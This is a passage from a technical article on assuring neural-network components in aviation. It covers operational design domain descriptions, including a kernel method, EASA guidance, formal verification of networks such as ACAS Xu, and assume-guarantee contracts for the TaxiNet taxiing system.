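The same paper proposes a test for whether two domains express the same problem. They count as similar if they generate the same set of outputs, ignoring inputs that take up no volume. The triangle above, with x1 + x2 as its output, is similar to the interval from 0 to 2 because both produce every number from 0 to 2. By design, the test ignores what the parameters mean and how often each output occurs. Wet and dry taxiways would therefore be similar domains if both led to the same set of steering angles, so similarity does not justify applying a safety argument for one domain to the other.

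### Tables, polytopes and hulls

The simplest description is a table of ranges. Anybody can read it, and it can include entries such as "light rain" that have no obvious number, but ranges alone cannot express a relation between conditions. Machine-readable formats also exist, such as OpenODD from the industry association ASAM.

Operating conditions can be described with a convex polytope, a region with flat faces, one for each linear inequality. A triangle, for example, is a polytope with three. An expert can write the inequalities, and a program can check whether a point is in the region by putting its coordinates into each of them. However, flat faces can only approximate a curved boundary. The sideways force on a turning car grows with the square of its speed, so the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable combinations of speed and turning radius is curved. A convex polytope also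 can't exactly represent a region with holes or dents.

A convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains a set of data points. In two dimensions, it is shaped like a rubber band stretched round pins in a board. A computer can calculate it without expert input, but the hull includes every gap between the points. If TaxiNet's records came from ten to noon and from four to six, the hull would include the early afternoon, when the aircraft's shadow crosses the picture.

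Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center released a fourth form in January 2026 and have since revised it. It also starts from data but leaves the gaps open.

| Form | Source | Relations it can express | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of ranges | Experts | None | Admits impossible and dangerous combinations |
| Convex polytope | Experts | Linear ones | No curves, holes or dents |
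| Convex hull | Data | Whatever the data's outline captures | Fills the gaps between data points |
| Kernel region | Data, with some settings from experts | Curves, holes and separate islands | Leaves out anything far from the data |

### The kernel method

The method takes recorded conditions that belong to the domain and uses each as an *anchor point*. Around every anchor it places a kernel, here a bell-shaped function that gives each possible condition x a *local affinity* between 0 and 1. For anchor number i,

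αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ [(d₁/w₁)² + … + (dₙ/wₙ)²])

where d₁ is the distance between x and the anchor along the first parameter, w₁ is the kernel's width along that parameter, and so on for all n parameters. The affinity is 1 at the anchor itself. It falls to 0.61 one width away and 0.14 two widths away.

The local affinities combine into one number:

α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x))

The symbol ∏ denotes the product of the terms for all the anchors. The formula is the same as that for the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs, although an affinity is not a probability. A condition counts as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold.

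Suppose a taxiing condition has an affinity of 0.6 to one anchor, 0.5 to another, and almost none to the rest. The combined affinity is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the condition is inside the operating region, although neither affinity alone would reach the threshold.

Small affinities can add up in the same way. A thousand anchors with an affinity of 0.002 each, all about three and a half widths away, combine to 0.86, so the condition would be inside the domain without being close to anything on record. The kernel widths therefore have to shrink as the data becomes denser. Christensen and colleagues tie them to the typical gap between neighbouring anchors and give isolated anchors much narrower kernels, so that a single odd record extends the domain very little. In one of their tests with fixed widths, the region extended 1.0 units past the true boundary at first and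 3.4 units after they added anchors. With widths tied to the gaps, the excess shrank to 0.1 units.

The threshold comes from conformal calibration on held-out records. This limits the share of new, exchangeable records that the region wrongly excludes, but not how much the region wrongly includes.

The method can use conditions known to be outside the domain. Engineers set a maximum affinity for these points, below the threshold. The program finds the outside point that exceeds this limit by the most, narrows the kernel that contributes most to that point's affinity, and repeats until every outside point is within the limit. The anchors do not move.

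Suppose that the condition in the example is dangerous, the limit is 0.1, and each step halves the square of one kernel's width. Each step then squares that kernel's affinity at the point. The first step reduces 0.6 to 0.36 and the second reduces 0.5 to 0.25, so the combined affinity drops from 0.8 to 0.52. After five steps it is 0.08, which is below the limit. This only deals with recorded outside points, so an unrecorded dangerous condition may remain inside the region.

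### How much of a known domain the method recovers

Christensen and colleagues first tried the method on invented domains whose true shape they knew, with 1,000 anchors each. They measured overlap by dividing the area shared by the reconstructed and true regions by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1. These results are for a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| True shape | Kernel method | Convex hull |
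|---|---|---|
| Two separate discs | 0.855 | 0.488 |
| Banana | 0.775 | 0.338 |
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 |

The hull's narrow win on the ring is misleading. The hole takes up only a sixteenth of the disc, so filling it in adds little area. If the hole were the set of conditions in which aircraft crash, the hull would include all of them, whereas the kernel method's errors lay mostly in a thin rim along the boundary.

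The kernel method did slightly worse than standard statistical methods. On every shape, at least one of those methods better ranked test points by how likely they were to belong. Christensen and colleagues stress that the same records give the same region in any order, and that the procedure always brings known outside points under the limit. They don't claim superior accuracy. They left out neural-network detectors because a learned detector would need its own ODD.

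An invented domain with five parameters was much harder. At a threshold of 0.5, the region included 86% of the test points that should have been outside it. Calibrated thresholds corrected most of these errors. Across three domains, including the five-parameter one, they excluded at least 93.6% of outside points. The fixed threshold of 0.7 in the worked example is therefore only an illustration. In the aviation experiments, the calibrated thresholds were 0.992 and 0.986.

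Those experiments used two research versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, VCAS for vertical manoeuvres and HCAS for horizontal ones. The researchers already knew the intended domain of each. They had 622,110 recorded states for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS, and then tested a million points per system. Over 99% of the points the method accepted belonged to the domain, compared with 79% of all test points for VCAS and 74% for HCAS.

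The method's thresholds were set to exclude at most 10% of new records, but they excluded 41% of the VCAS test points that belonged to the domain and 54% of the HCAS ones. The calibration was still valid, because the 10% limit applies only to new states that resemble the recorded ones, and the records contained no states from large parts of either domain.

In a further experiment, the researchers removed from the VCAS domain all states in which two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly included 54.7% of held-out points from the removed piece. The kernel method included 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% when it was given the piece's other records as outside points. The experiment was presumably a test of geometry only, since a collision-avoidance system needs to work in those states.

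### Data that fits the description and still doesn't belong

The kernel method can use only the parameters someone chose to record. Kaakai and colleagues pay more attention to that choice. They sort parameters into environmental ones (such as wind, temperature or image brightness), operational ones (such as altitude and pitch angle) and system health ones, which specify whether the component must also cope with a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. A description may also record how often each value occurs, which helps testers choose test cases.

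The paper's main example is a learned component for take-off. Its specified domain covers speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little take-off data from below sea level, so the engineers restrict the model inside the component to altitudes of 0 feet and above. The paper then classifies the data this model could receive.

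| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Limits that meet at a corner of the domain | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | A combination of limits that does not occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
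| Outlier | Data outside the domain | Mach 0.5 at sea level |
| Inlier | Wrong data that looks normal | An altitude of 20,000 feet that a scaling error turns into 2,000 |
| Novelty | Data that fits every stated parameter but would be outside if the description were complete | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

A data point's category depends on whether it is judged against the domain of the model or that of the component containing it. Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level is an outlier for the model but a corner case for the component, which must therefore detect such data and keep it from reaching the model.

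The outlier in the table comes from heavy cargo aircraft, which often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude these aircraft, or they missed a requirement and will discover it in service. In the second case, the actual operating domain extends to Mach 0.5, beyond the specified limit of Mach 0.4.

Novelty is the most troublesome category. In the warm-air example, the description omits air temperature. Warm air changes the relation between an aircraft's speed and its Mach number, so the model receives an ordinary-looking input and responds in a way suited to different conditions. Kaakai and colleagues point out that a monitor may be unable to detect this. If engineers had known which feature to monitor, they would have included it in the description. Sometimes the output goes outside its permitted range, which reveals the problem.

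TaxiNet's sunny afternoon is a novelty in this sense because it meets the stated limit on the sun's height, and excluding it would require another parameter, such as cloud cover or the sun's direction relative to the aircraft. Once engineers add that parameter, the afternoon becomes an outlier that a monitor built from the description can detect.

### What European regulators ask for

EASA has turned much of this into numbered objectives for companies that seek approval. An applicant begins with a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system and how, and must include the operational domain and the known limitations and assumptions. The applicant then defines the parameters of the learned component's ODD and traces each one, where possible, to a parameter of the operational domain. The range of one parameter may depend on the value of another, so the guidance allows for an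 ontology.

Further requirements follow from the domain. The component must monitor whether it is inside its ODD, and the applicant must set standards for the data, including its origin, accuracy, completeness and representativeness. Specialists in both the surrounding system and the learned component should then review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies. The guidance also tells applicants to look for edge cases, infeasible corner cases, inliers, novelties and outliers, terms that Kaakai and colleagues also use.

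EASA limits how critical a learned component may be. Aviation grades equipment from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The agency will initially accept supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples with known answers, only at level C or below. Whether a network like TaxiNet could qualify would depend on how severe safety assessors judge a taxiway excursion to be.

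All of this is guidance, and the rules are still being developed. The objectives above come from Issue 02 of the agency's concept paper, dated March 2024. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with a remote human or no human.

In November 2025 EASA also published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it says responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still listed NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and suggested that authorities ask applicants where the boundaries of the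 intended domain lie and what the system should not be used for.

Industry is writing its own standard in parallel. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that develop aviation standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main document is called both ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation, gave a publication target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and nothing above level C.

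### Should experts or data come first?

In EASA's guidance, experts first define the operational design domain (ODD), which then serves as a framework for selecting and collecting data. This order lets engineers check whether their data leaves parts of the domain uncovered. The check would find no gaps if they had drawn the domain around the data, because the data would then cover it by construction.

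Experts can also include conditions that nobody has recorded yet, and exclude conditions that are common but dangerous. Data tends to reflect what was easy to collect. Test crews prefer good weather, working hours and the airport nearest the factory, so a domain computed from their records might cover little else. Such a domain stays within the evidence, but it can include conditions that are frequent and unsafe. If the simulator runs by Fremont and colleagues were TaxiNet's records, the kernel method would put the conditions of the failed runs inside the domain unless somebody had labelled them as outside. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They have also not tested the method on mislabelled records, or under distribution shift between development and use.

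The case for using data is that experts also get domains wrong. Competent people could plausibly leave cargo aircraft out of the take-off domain. Experts who can't work out how a dozen weather parameters depend on one another will probably specify a range for each, which allows combinations that never occur and others that nobody has tested. For an older system with years of records but no adequate description, the records may be the best starting point.

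Deriving the domain from data still requires experts. Christensen and colleagues describe the method as fully automatic "given documented assurance inputs", but those inputs involve a good deal of judgment. Somebody has to choose the parameters, label the outside points, and decide how many genuine conditions the region may exclude. A parameter that nobody thought of will be missing from both the data and the experts' table, so neither approach solves the problem of novelty.

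It seems best for experts to define the domain and for data to test it, which is close to the supporting role that Christensen and colleagues claim for their method. The disagreements between the two are then the useful result. Any part of the experts' domain without data is undetermined unless some other argument covers it, and engineers should either collect data there or remove that part from the domain. Records from outside the domain, such as a cargo aircraft at Mach 0.5, mean that operators are already using the system in conditions where nobody has vouched for its behavior.

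In the collision-avoidance example, 41% of the VCAS test points belonged to the intended domain but lay outside the data-derived one, which gives an idea of how large such a disagreement can be. This figure is not a share of flights, because the researchers drew half of their test points evenly across the whole range of conditions, including states that may hardly ever occur. Someone who knows how aircraft meet in practice would have to decide which of those gaps need more data and which to exclude from the domain.

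## Proving which inputs a network handles correctly

An operational design domain specifies where a network is supposed to work, but not whether its outputs there are acceptable. For some networks, a computer can determine whether every input in a region produces an acceptable output, including inputs nobody has tried.

The verifier receives a region R of inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs. It tries to prove that

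for all x in R, f(x) is in Y

where f is the function the network computes.

### Two inputs and one neuron

A very small network is enough to show how the proof works:

f(x1, x2) = max(0, 2·x1 − x2)

The network's single neuron computes a weighted sum, z = 2·x1 − x2, and replaces any negative result with 0. This replacement is called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), and large networks apply it thousands of times. Each input ranges from 0 to 1, so the input region R is the unit square, and the requirement allows outputs up to 1.

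We can find the answer here by hand. The output exceeds 1 where 2·x1 − x2 > 1, and this region is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Its area is ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, so the true safe share of the square is 75%.

Nobody can draw such a picture for a network with thousands of neurons, so verifiers use *bound propagation*. The verifier starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and calculates the lowest and highest values that could result at each layer. It finds the upper limit of a weighted sum by multiplying each positive weight by the upper limit of its input and each negative weight by the lower limit, then adding the products. On the whole square, this gives 2 × 1 − 0 = 2. The lower limit is 2 × 0 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU raises to 0. The output is therefore between 0 and 2, and since 2 is not allowed, these bounds don't prove that the network handles the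 whole square correctly.

The program then splits the square at x1 = 0.5. In the left half, the upper limit is 2 × 0.5 − 0 = 1, so the proof succeeds there. In the right half, the upper limit is still 2, so the program cuts that half into four pieces.

| Box | Share of the square | Output limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 from 0 to 0.5, x2 from 0 to 1 | 50% | 0 to 1 | Safe |
| x1 from 0.5 to 0.75, x2 from 0.5 to 1 | 12.5% | 0 to 1 | Safe |
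| x1 from 0.5 to 0.75, x2 from 0 to 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.5 to 1.5 | Undetermined |
| x1 from 0.75 to 1, x2 from 0.5 to 1 | 12.5% | 0.5 to 1.5 | Undetermined |
| x1 from 0.75 to 1, x2 from 0 to 0.5 | 12.5% | 1 to 2 | Unsafe, except for one corner point |

Now 62.5% of the square is proven safe, 12.5% is proven unsafe, and 25% is undetermined. The edge of the triangle runs diagonally through both undetermined boxes, so half of each is in fact safe.

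Cutting an undetermined box into four gives one safe box, one unsafe box and two undetermined ones. Each round halves the undetermined area and doubles the number of undetermined boxes. After five more rounds, less than 1% of the square is undetermined, spread over 64 boxes. Some area always remains undetermined because rectangles cannot fit a diagonal edge exactly.

Splitting input ranges is practical only when the network has few inputs. Halving each input's range gives four boxes for two inputs, 1,024 for ten, and a 309-digit number of boxes for a 32 × 32 greyscale image.

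In deeper networks, bound propagation with plain intervals can also return limits that are too wide. Suppose two neurons both pass on x1 and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method treats the two values as unrelated and returns limits of −1 and 1. This excess width builds up from layer to layer, so the program may fail to prove that a box is safe even when it is.

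### Slanted bounds and splits on neurons

Better verifiers keep track of how each value depends on the inputs. If a neuron's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output after the ReLU is never more than

u(z − l) / (u − l)

which is a straight line above the bend in the ReLU. On the unit square, l is −1 and u is 2, so the output is at most 2(z + 1)/3. That is no more than 1 wherever z ≤ 0.5. Without splitting anything, the program has proven that the output is allowed wherever 2·x1 − x2 ≤ 0.5, which is half the square. Intervals proved nothing at this stage.

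The program can also split on the neuron instead of an input. If z is negative, the output is exactly 0. Otherwise, the output is exactly z, which is allowed up to 1. Together, the two cases cover every point where 2·x1 − x2 ≤ 1. This is the full 75%, which no number of rectangles could cover completely.

Each ReLU in a network is either active or inactive, so a network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ combinations of these states. In each combination, the network is a linear function that a program can check exactly, so a search through them must end in principle. In practice, the speed of the search depends on how many ReLUs can be shown to stay active or inactive from bounds on their inputs, without checking the two states separately.

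### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, became the standard test case. Its designers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which might not fit on certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

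An earlier certification method tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out bad advice between the tested points. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier of the same name and applied it to the system's networks, each of which has 300 ReLUs in six layers. The verifier splits on a neuron only after repeated attempts to avoid it. After it had split on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often settled the rest.

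| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proven for 41, out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proven for 1, false for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proven for all |
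| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proven |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the other aircraft is already far away. The property was too strict, which shows that a counterexample can reveal a mistake in the specification as well as in the network.

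The proofs for the first property took about 110 hours in total. Verifiers have since become much faster. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three programs settled all 186 combinations of network and property in the ACAS Xu benchmark, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved that the property held in 139 combinations and found counterexamples in the other 47.

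### Region contracts

People who knew how a collision-avoidance system should behave wrote the ACAS Xu properties. Where nobody can write such properties, engineers can look for candidate regions in the data. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) starts from inputs whose right answers, or labels, are known. It groups nearby inputs into as many clusters as there are labels, then keeps splitting any cluster with several labels until every cluster has only one. The centre and radius of each cluster define a region in which all inputs, not just the recorded ones, should have the same label.

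A verifier then checks each region against one wrong label at a time, so it can prove something useful even when the region is not completely safe. For a network that reads traffic lights, a proof that it never mistakes red for green is valuable even if it sometimes mistakes green for yellow. Small regions also keep the proofs manageable. Verifying even a simple network is NP-complete, so no known method avoids extremely long running times in the worst case.

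Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, turn each proven region into a *contract*. Its assumption is that the input lies in the region, and its guarantee is that the network returns the stated label. From 2,662,704 ACAS Xu inputs with known advice, they obtained 177 regions with a proof. In 125 of them, the network never gives any wrong advice. In the other 52, the proof rules out only particular wrong advice. One of the contracts guarantees "clear of conflict" whenever

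|x₁ − 0.19| + |x₂ − 0.31| + |x₃ − 0.28| + |x₄ − 0.33| + |x₅ − 0.33| ≤ 0.28

where x₁ to x₅ are the distance, the two angles and the two speeds, each rescaled to a common range. An input that matches the centre except for a distance of 0.25 and a last speed of 0.43 is 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16 away, so the contract covers it.

If each rescaled value has a range of width 1, such a region takes up at most 0.56⁵/120 of the input space, or about 0.05%. 177 regions of that size would cover no more than about 8%. For inputs outside every contract, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu propose run-time guards that switch the system to a fail-safe action. If encounters between aircraft often produced inputs outside the proven regions, these guards would trigger often.

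The contracts also assume that inputs between similar, identically labelled examples should have the same label. This is plausible deep inside a dense cluster but less plausible near its edge. If a cluster happened to span a narrow band of situations in which the aircraft should turn, the verifier could correctly prove that the network always advises "clear of conflict" throughout the cluster, even though that advice would be wrong within the band.

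### Working backwards from the output

One can also start from the allowed outputs and find the inputs that lead to them, rather than propose a region and check it. *PREMAP* (2024) calls the set of such inputs within a chosen range the *restricted preimage*. Ordinary verification determines whether every input in the range gives an allowed output, whereas the preimage shows which inputs do. In the example above, the restricted preimage is the 75% of the square where 2·x1 − x2 ≤ 1.

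Computing the exact set of inputs that a network handles correctly is rarely practical. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) explains that for ReLU and other piecewise-linear networks, the preimage of a flat-sided set of outputs (the inputs that map into it) is a union of flat-sided regions, possibly exponentially many. *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2022) also concludes that exact computation takes too long for large networks.

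Programs therefore calculate two approximations. An *under-approximation* contains only inputs with allowed outputs, so it is proven safe. An *over-approximation* contains all such inputs and possibly others, so everything outside it is unsafe. Inputs between the two are undetermined. In the example, the slanted upper bound gave an under-approximation covering half the square. A ReLU's output is never less than its input z, so every point where z exceeds 1 is unsafe. This simpler lower bound identifies the whole unsafe triangle without a split.

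*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) improved this method in a program called PREMAP2. The program calculates slanted bounds, finds the part of the range with the largest estimated gap, and splits on the neuron whose bounds look loosest. By default, it stops refining an under-approximation that covers 90% of the estimated preimage. (The single neuron's first bound covered 50/75, or 67%, and one split raised that to 100%.) If the program stops early, the region it has found is smaller but still proven.

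For a small network that advises aircraft on vertical manoeuvres, PREMAP2 reached 96% in 0.8 seconds. A harder test used 32 × 32 pixel pictures of traffic signs, in which a rectangular patch of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels could take any colours. PREMAP2 had ten minutes to map the colourings that left the network's answer unchanged. It reached the 90% target in 85% of cases for a network with fully connected layers and in 70% for a convolutional network, the usual design for images. The original PREMAP reached the target in 50% and 36% of cases, respectively.

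The regions are proven, but the percentages are estimates from random samples. With 2,000 samples, the 90% confidence intervals were mostly less than one percentage point wide. The percentages also measure shares of volume rather than probabilities. By default, PREMAP2 gives a patch of random coloured dots the same weight as a plain white sticker, although only the sticker is likely to appear on a road sign. Users can supply other weights.

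### How large a network can be

Kaulen and colleagues found that the best programs in the 2025 competition had converged on bound propagation combined with splitting, running on graphics processors. The results below show that a network's size can be a misleading measure of how hard it is to verify.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Settled by the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
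| Image generator joined to a distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

The best program left 75 of the vision transformer cases unsettled, although these networks are about two thousand times smaller than VGG-16 and each colour value could change by only 1/255 of its range. The benchmark's designers had removed pictures that were easy to prove or easy to attack, so the score understates performance on ordinary pictures. But transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, and the ones tested had only two or three layers.

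Bensalem and colleagues wrote in 2023 that exact methods were limited by either the number of neurons or the number of inputs that could vary. They doubted that such methods would scale to modern networks and argued for statistical guarantees instead. The 138-million-parameter result shows that size alone is no longer a barrier for some questions. It is weak evidence against their wider point, since the benchmark consists of 18 questions about small changes to specific images.

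The verifier may also be wrong. One benchmark in the competition consisted of 50 tasks with hidden counterexamples, so no valid proof could exist. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for every task, but NeuralSAT returned proofs for 12 and CORA for 18. Because of rounding, some counterexamples also break the requirement on one computer but not on another. A list of assumptions should therefore include the correctness of the verifier and of the arithmetic on the aircraft's computer. Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

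### Fog and glare

ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so a region of inputs describes a physical situation. A camera network's inputs are pixel values, and proofs about it usually cover every picture in which each pixel is within a set amount of the same pixel in a recorded picture. The main objection to these proofs is that fog and glare do not change pictures in that way.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255, and a picture of a road has tarmac at 110, a painted centreline at 180 and a black tyre mark at 0. Light fog mixes every pixel with 20% of a pale grey of 200. This raises the tarmac to 128 and the line to 184, so the line is still visible. It also raises the tyre mark to 40, so a region that includes the foggy picture must allow each pixel to change by 40. But that region also includes a picture in which the tarmac is 35 brighter and the line 35 darker. Both are then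 145, and no network could steer by the line because it has vanished. Any limit below 40, such as the single step of brightness in the transformer benchmark, excludes the foggy picture. No limit therefore gives a region that includes the fog and that a good network could handle correctly throughout.

An engineer can instead describe the region by a physical parameter, such as the density of fog. A formula that simulates fog by mixing grey into the picture is added to the front of the network as an extra layer, and the share of grey varies from 0 to 20%. The region is then a line of increasingly foggy pictures, and bound propagation works as before. However, the proof now also depends on the formula describing real fog accurately. This formula treats near and distant tarmac alike, although real fog hides distant objects more.

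Similar methods can handle camera movement. The MetaRoom benchmark uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room to calculate how each pixel could change as the camera moves. The best program settled all 100 cases, proving that the network was correct in 97. But the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or a 4,000th of a degree, and a taxiing aircraft's camera surely shakes more. The proofs also assume that the scan still matches the room.

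To model glare, Björklund and colleagues marked a triangle on a picture of a stop sign and let each pixel inside it take any value between its recorded brightness and white. This assumes that a sunbeam only adds brightness and only inside the triangle, so it doesn't cover glare that washes out the rest of the picture. The input region also includes many speckled pictures that no sunbeam would produce, so a counterexample might never occur in reality.

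All of these proofs start from a recorded picture, so they don't cover other positions on the taxiway. A *generative model*, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, removes that restriction. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark that joins such a model to an image-based controller for the same taxiing task as TaxiNet. The combined network's four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 representing changes in the surroundings. The verifier checks whether the controller's output stays within a margin of a simple linear formula over a range of positions. Six of the seven verifiers settled all 60 cases, proving 59 and finding a counterexample in the other.

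The proofs apply to a real aircraft only if the generative model can match every picture the aircraft's camera could take with one from the same position that leads to the same steering command. The model would have to represent every difference in light, weather and tarmac with two numbers. If its training pictures were all taken in the late morning, the model might have no setting that puts an afternoon shadow across the line, and the proofs would not cover that shadow.

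Engineers can at least test this assumption. They can photograph the taxiway from surveyed positions at different times of day and search for settings of the two numbers that reproduce the controller's response to each photograph. If a photograph has no match, the proofs leave out the conditions under which it was taken. If every photograph has a match, the engineers have statistical evidence that future photographs will too, as long as there is no distribution shift.

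## Contracts between a learned component and the rest of the system

A proof about the outputs of TaxiNet's network doesn't establish that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, because that also depends on how the controller uses them and how the aircraft responds. The network is too large to analyse together with the rest of the system, and nobody can model exactly how light, weather and tarmac produce an image. Assume-guarantee reasoning splits the problem into two parts. The first is to prove that the system is safe if the learned component meets an assumption, and the second is to show that the component meets it.

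### The rule

Păsăreanu and colleagues write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the claim that every system containing the part M has the property P, as long as the system satisfies the assumption A. For TaxiNet, M₁ is the controller together with the aircraft, M₂ is the camera together with the network, and P is the pair of limits, 8 metres and 35 degrees. The rule is

⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ ⇒ ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

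where ∥ means that two parts run together, and "true" means that the claim needs no assumption. In words, if the controller and aircraft stay within the limits whenever the estimates satisfy A, and the camera and network always produce such estimates, then the complete system stays within the limits.

The first premise concerns only conventional parts, so a model checker can determine whether it holds. The second concerns the network and everything the camera might see, and is much harder to verify.

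The same reasoning extends to longer chains. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes systems in which a perception component guarantees a bound on its error, and a planning component relies on that bound to make its own guarantee. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying such systems, counts a run as satisfying a contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. A poor component can therefore look good if its assumption often fails. If the assumption holds in only 10% of runs, and the guarantee fails in half of those, the contract is satisfied in 95% of runs.

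The region contracts for the collision-avoidance networks also have this form, but the 2018 paper that introduced them did not show how such contracts could establish the safety of a whole aircraft. Five years later, Păsăreanu and colleagues showed how to connect the two by starting from the safety of the whole system and working back to the contract.

### Leaving the network out

One study removed the network from the model, allowed the estimates to take any value, and then computed which estimates the rest of the system could tolerate.

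The simplest model divides the taxiway into three bands. The centre band extends 2.7 metres either side of the centre line, and the left and right bands run from there to the 8-metre limit. The heading is left, straight or right, where "straight" means within about 11.7 degrees of the line's direction. Combining the three bands with the three headings gives nine possible estimates. The controller responds to each estimate with one of three commands (go straight, turn left or turn right), and each command follows from exactly three estimates.

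The aircraft moves in steps. If it is in the centre band, heading straight, and the controller turns right, it ends up in the right band, heading right. Another right turn would then exceed the heading limit, and going straight would take it off the taxiway. Only a left turn is safe, and it makes the aircraft parallel to the line again.

A program explores these steps and marks every run that ends in failure. It then moves each mark back past commands, which follow from estimates, and past changes in the true position, which the network cannot prevent. The mark stops at an estimate, because a different estimate could have avoided the failure. Deleting the marked estimates leaves the *weakest assumption*, which a network satisfies if and only if it keeps the modelled aircraft within the limits.

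For the three-band model, the result fits in a table.

| True position and heading | Commands that lead to failure | Tolerable estimates, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | None | 9 |
| Centre, heading left | Left | 6 |
| Centre, heading right | Right | 6 |
| Left band, straight | Left | 6 |
| Right band, straight | Right | 6 |
| Left band, heading left | Left, straight | 3 |
| Right band, heading right | Right, straight | 3 |

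Păsăreanu and colleagues translate the last row back into metres and degrees, with positive numbers to the right. If the aircraft is really between 2.7 and 8 metres from the line, with a heading between 11.66 and 35 degrees, the network must report one of the following:

- a distance between −2.7 and 2.7 metres, and a heading between 11.66 and 35 degrees
- a distance between 2.7 and 8 metres, and a heading between −11.67 and 11.66 degrees
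- a distance between 2.7 and 8 metres, and a heading between 11.66 and 35 degrees

This tolerates some very large errors. Suppose the aircraft is 7 metres right of the line and heading 20 degrees right. The network may place the aircraft exactly on the line, as long as it gets the heading right, because the controller will still turn left. But if the aircraft is 3 metres right of the line and heading 12 degrees right, and the network reports 2.6 metres and 11 degrees, the controller goes straight and the modelled aircraft leaves the taxiway. Only the second estimate is within the hazard analysis's bound of 1 metre and 5 degrees.

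The broad bands cause some of this. At taxi speed, a real aircraft 3 metres out and heading 12 degrees right would take nearly five seconds to reach the edge, and the controller would receive many more pictures in that time. The model is therefore too strict near the boundaries between bands. Even so, how much an error matters depends on the command it produces, and a single limit on the size of the error cannot capture that.

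Rules like this one are also convenient for testing, because an engineer can check them on individual pictures with known positions, without a recorded sequence. A network that meets all of them satisfies the weakest assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using them in training as well, so that the network learns to avoid dangerous errors but is allowed some of the others.

### Finer bands

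The assumption stays small as the model grows. These are the sizes and laptop computing times for a version that refers only to the estimates.

| Distance bands | States in the model of controller and aircraft | States in the assumption | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

The network isn't in the model, so its size doesn't affect these times, but the number of bands does. Going from 51 to 101 bands roughly quadrupled the number of states and made the computation 28 times slower, with only three headings in both cases. For cases where the method becomes too slow, Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping estimates that lead to the same decision.

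### An assumption that a monitor can check

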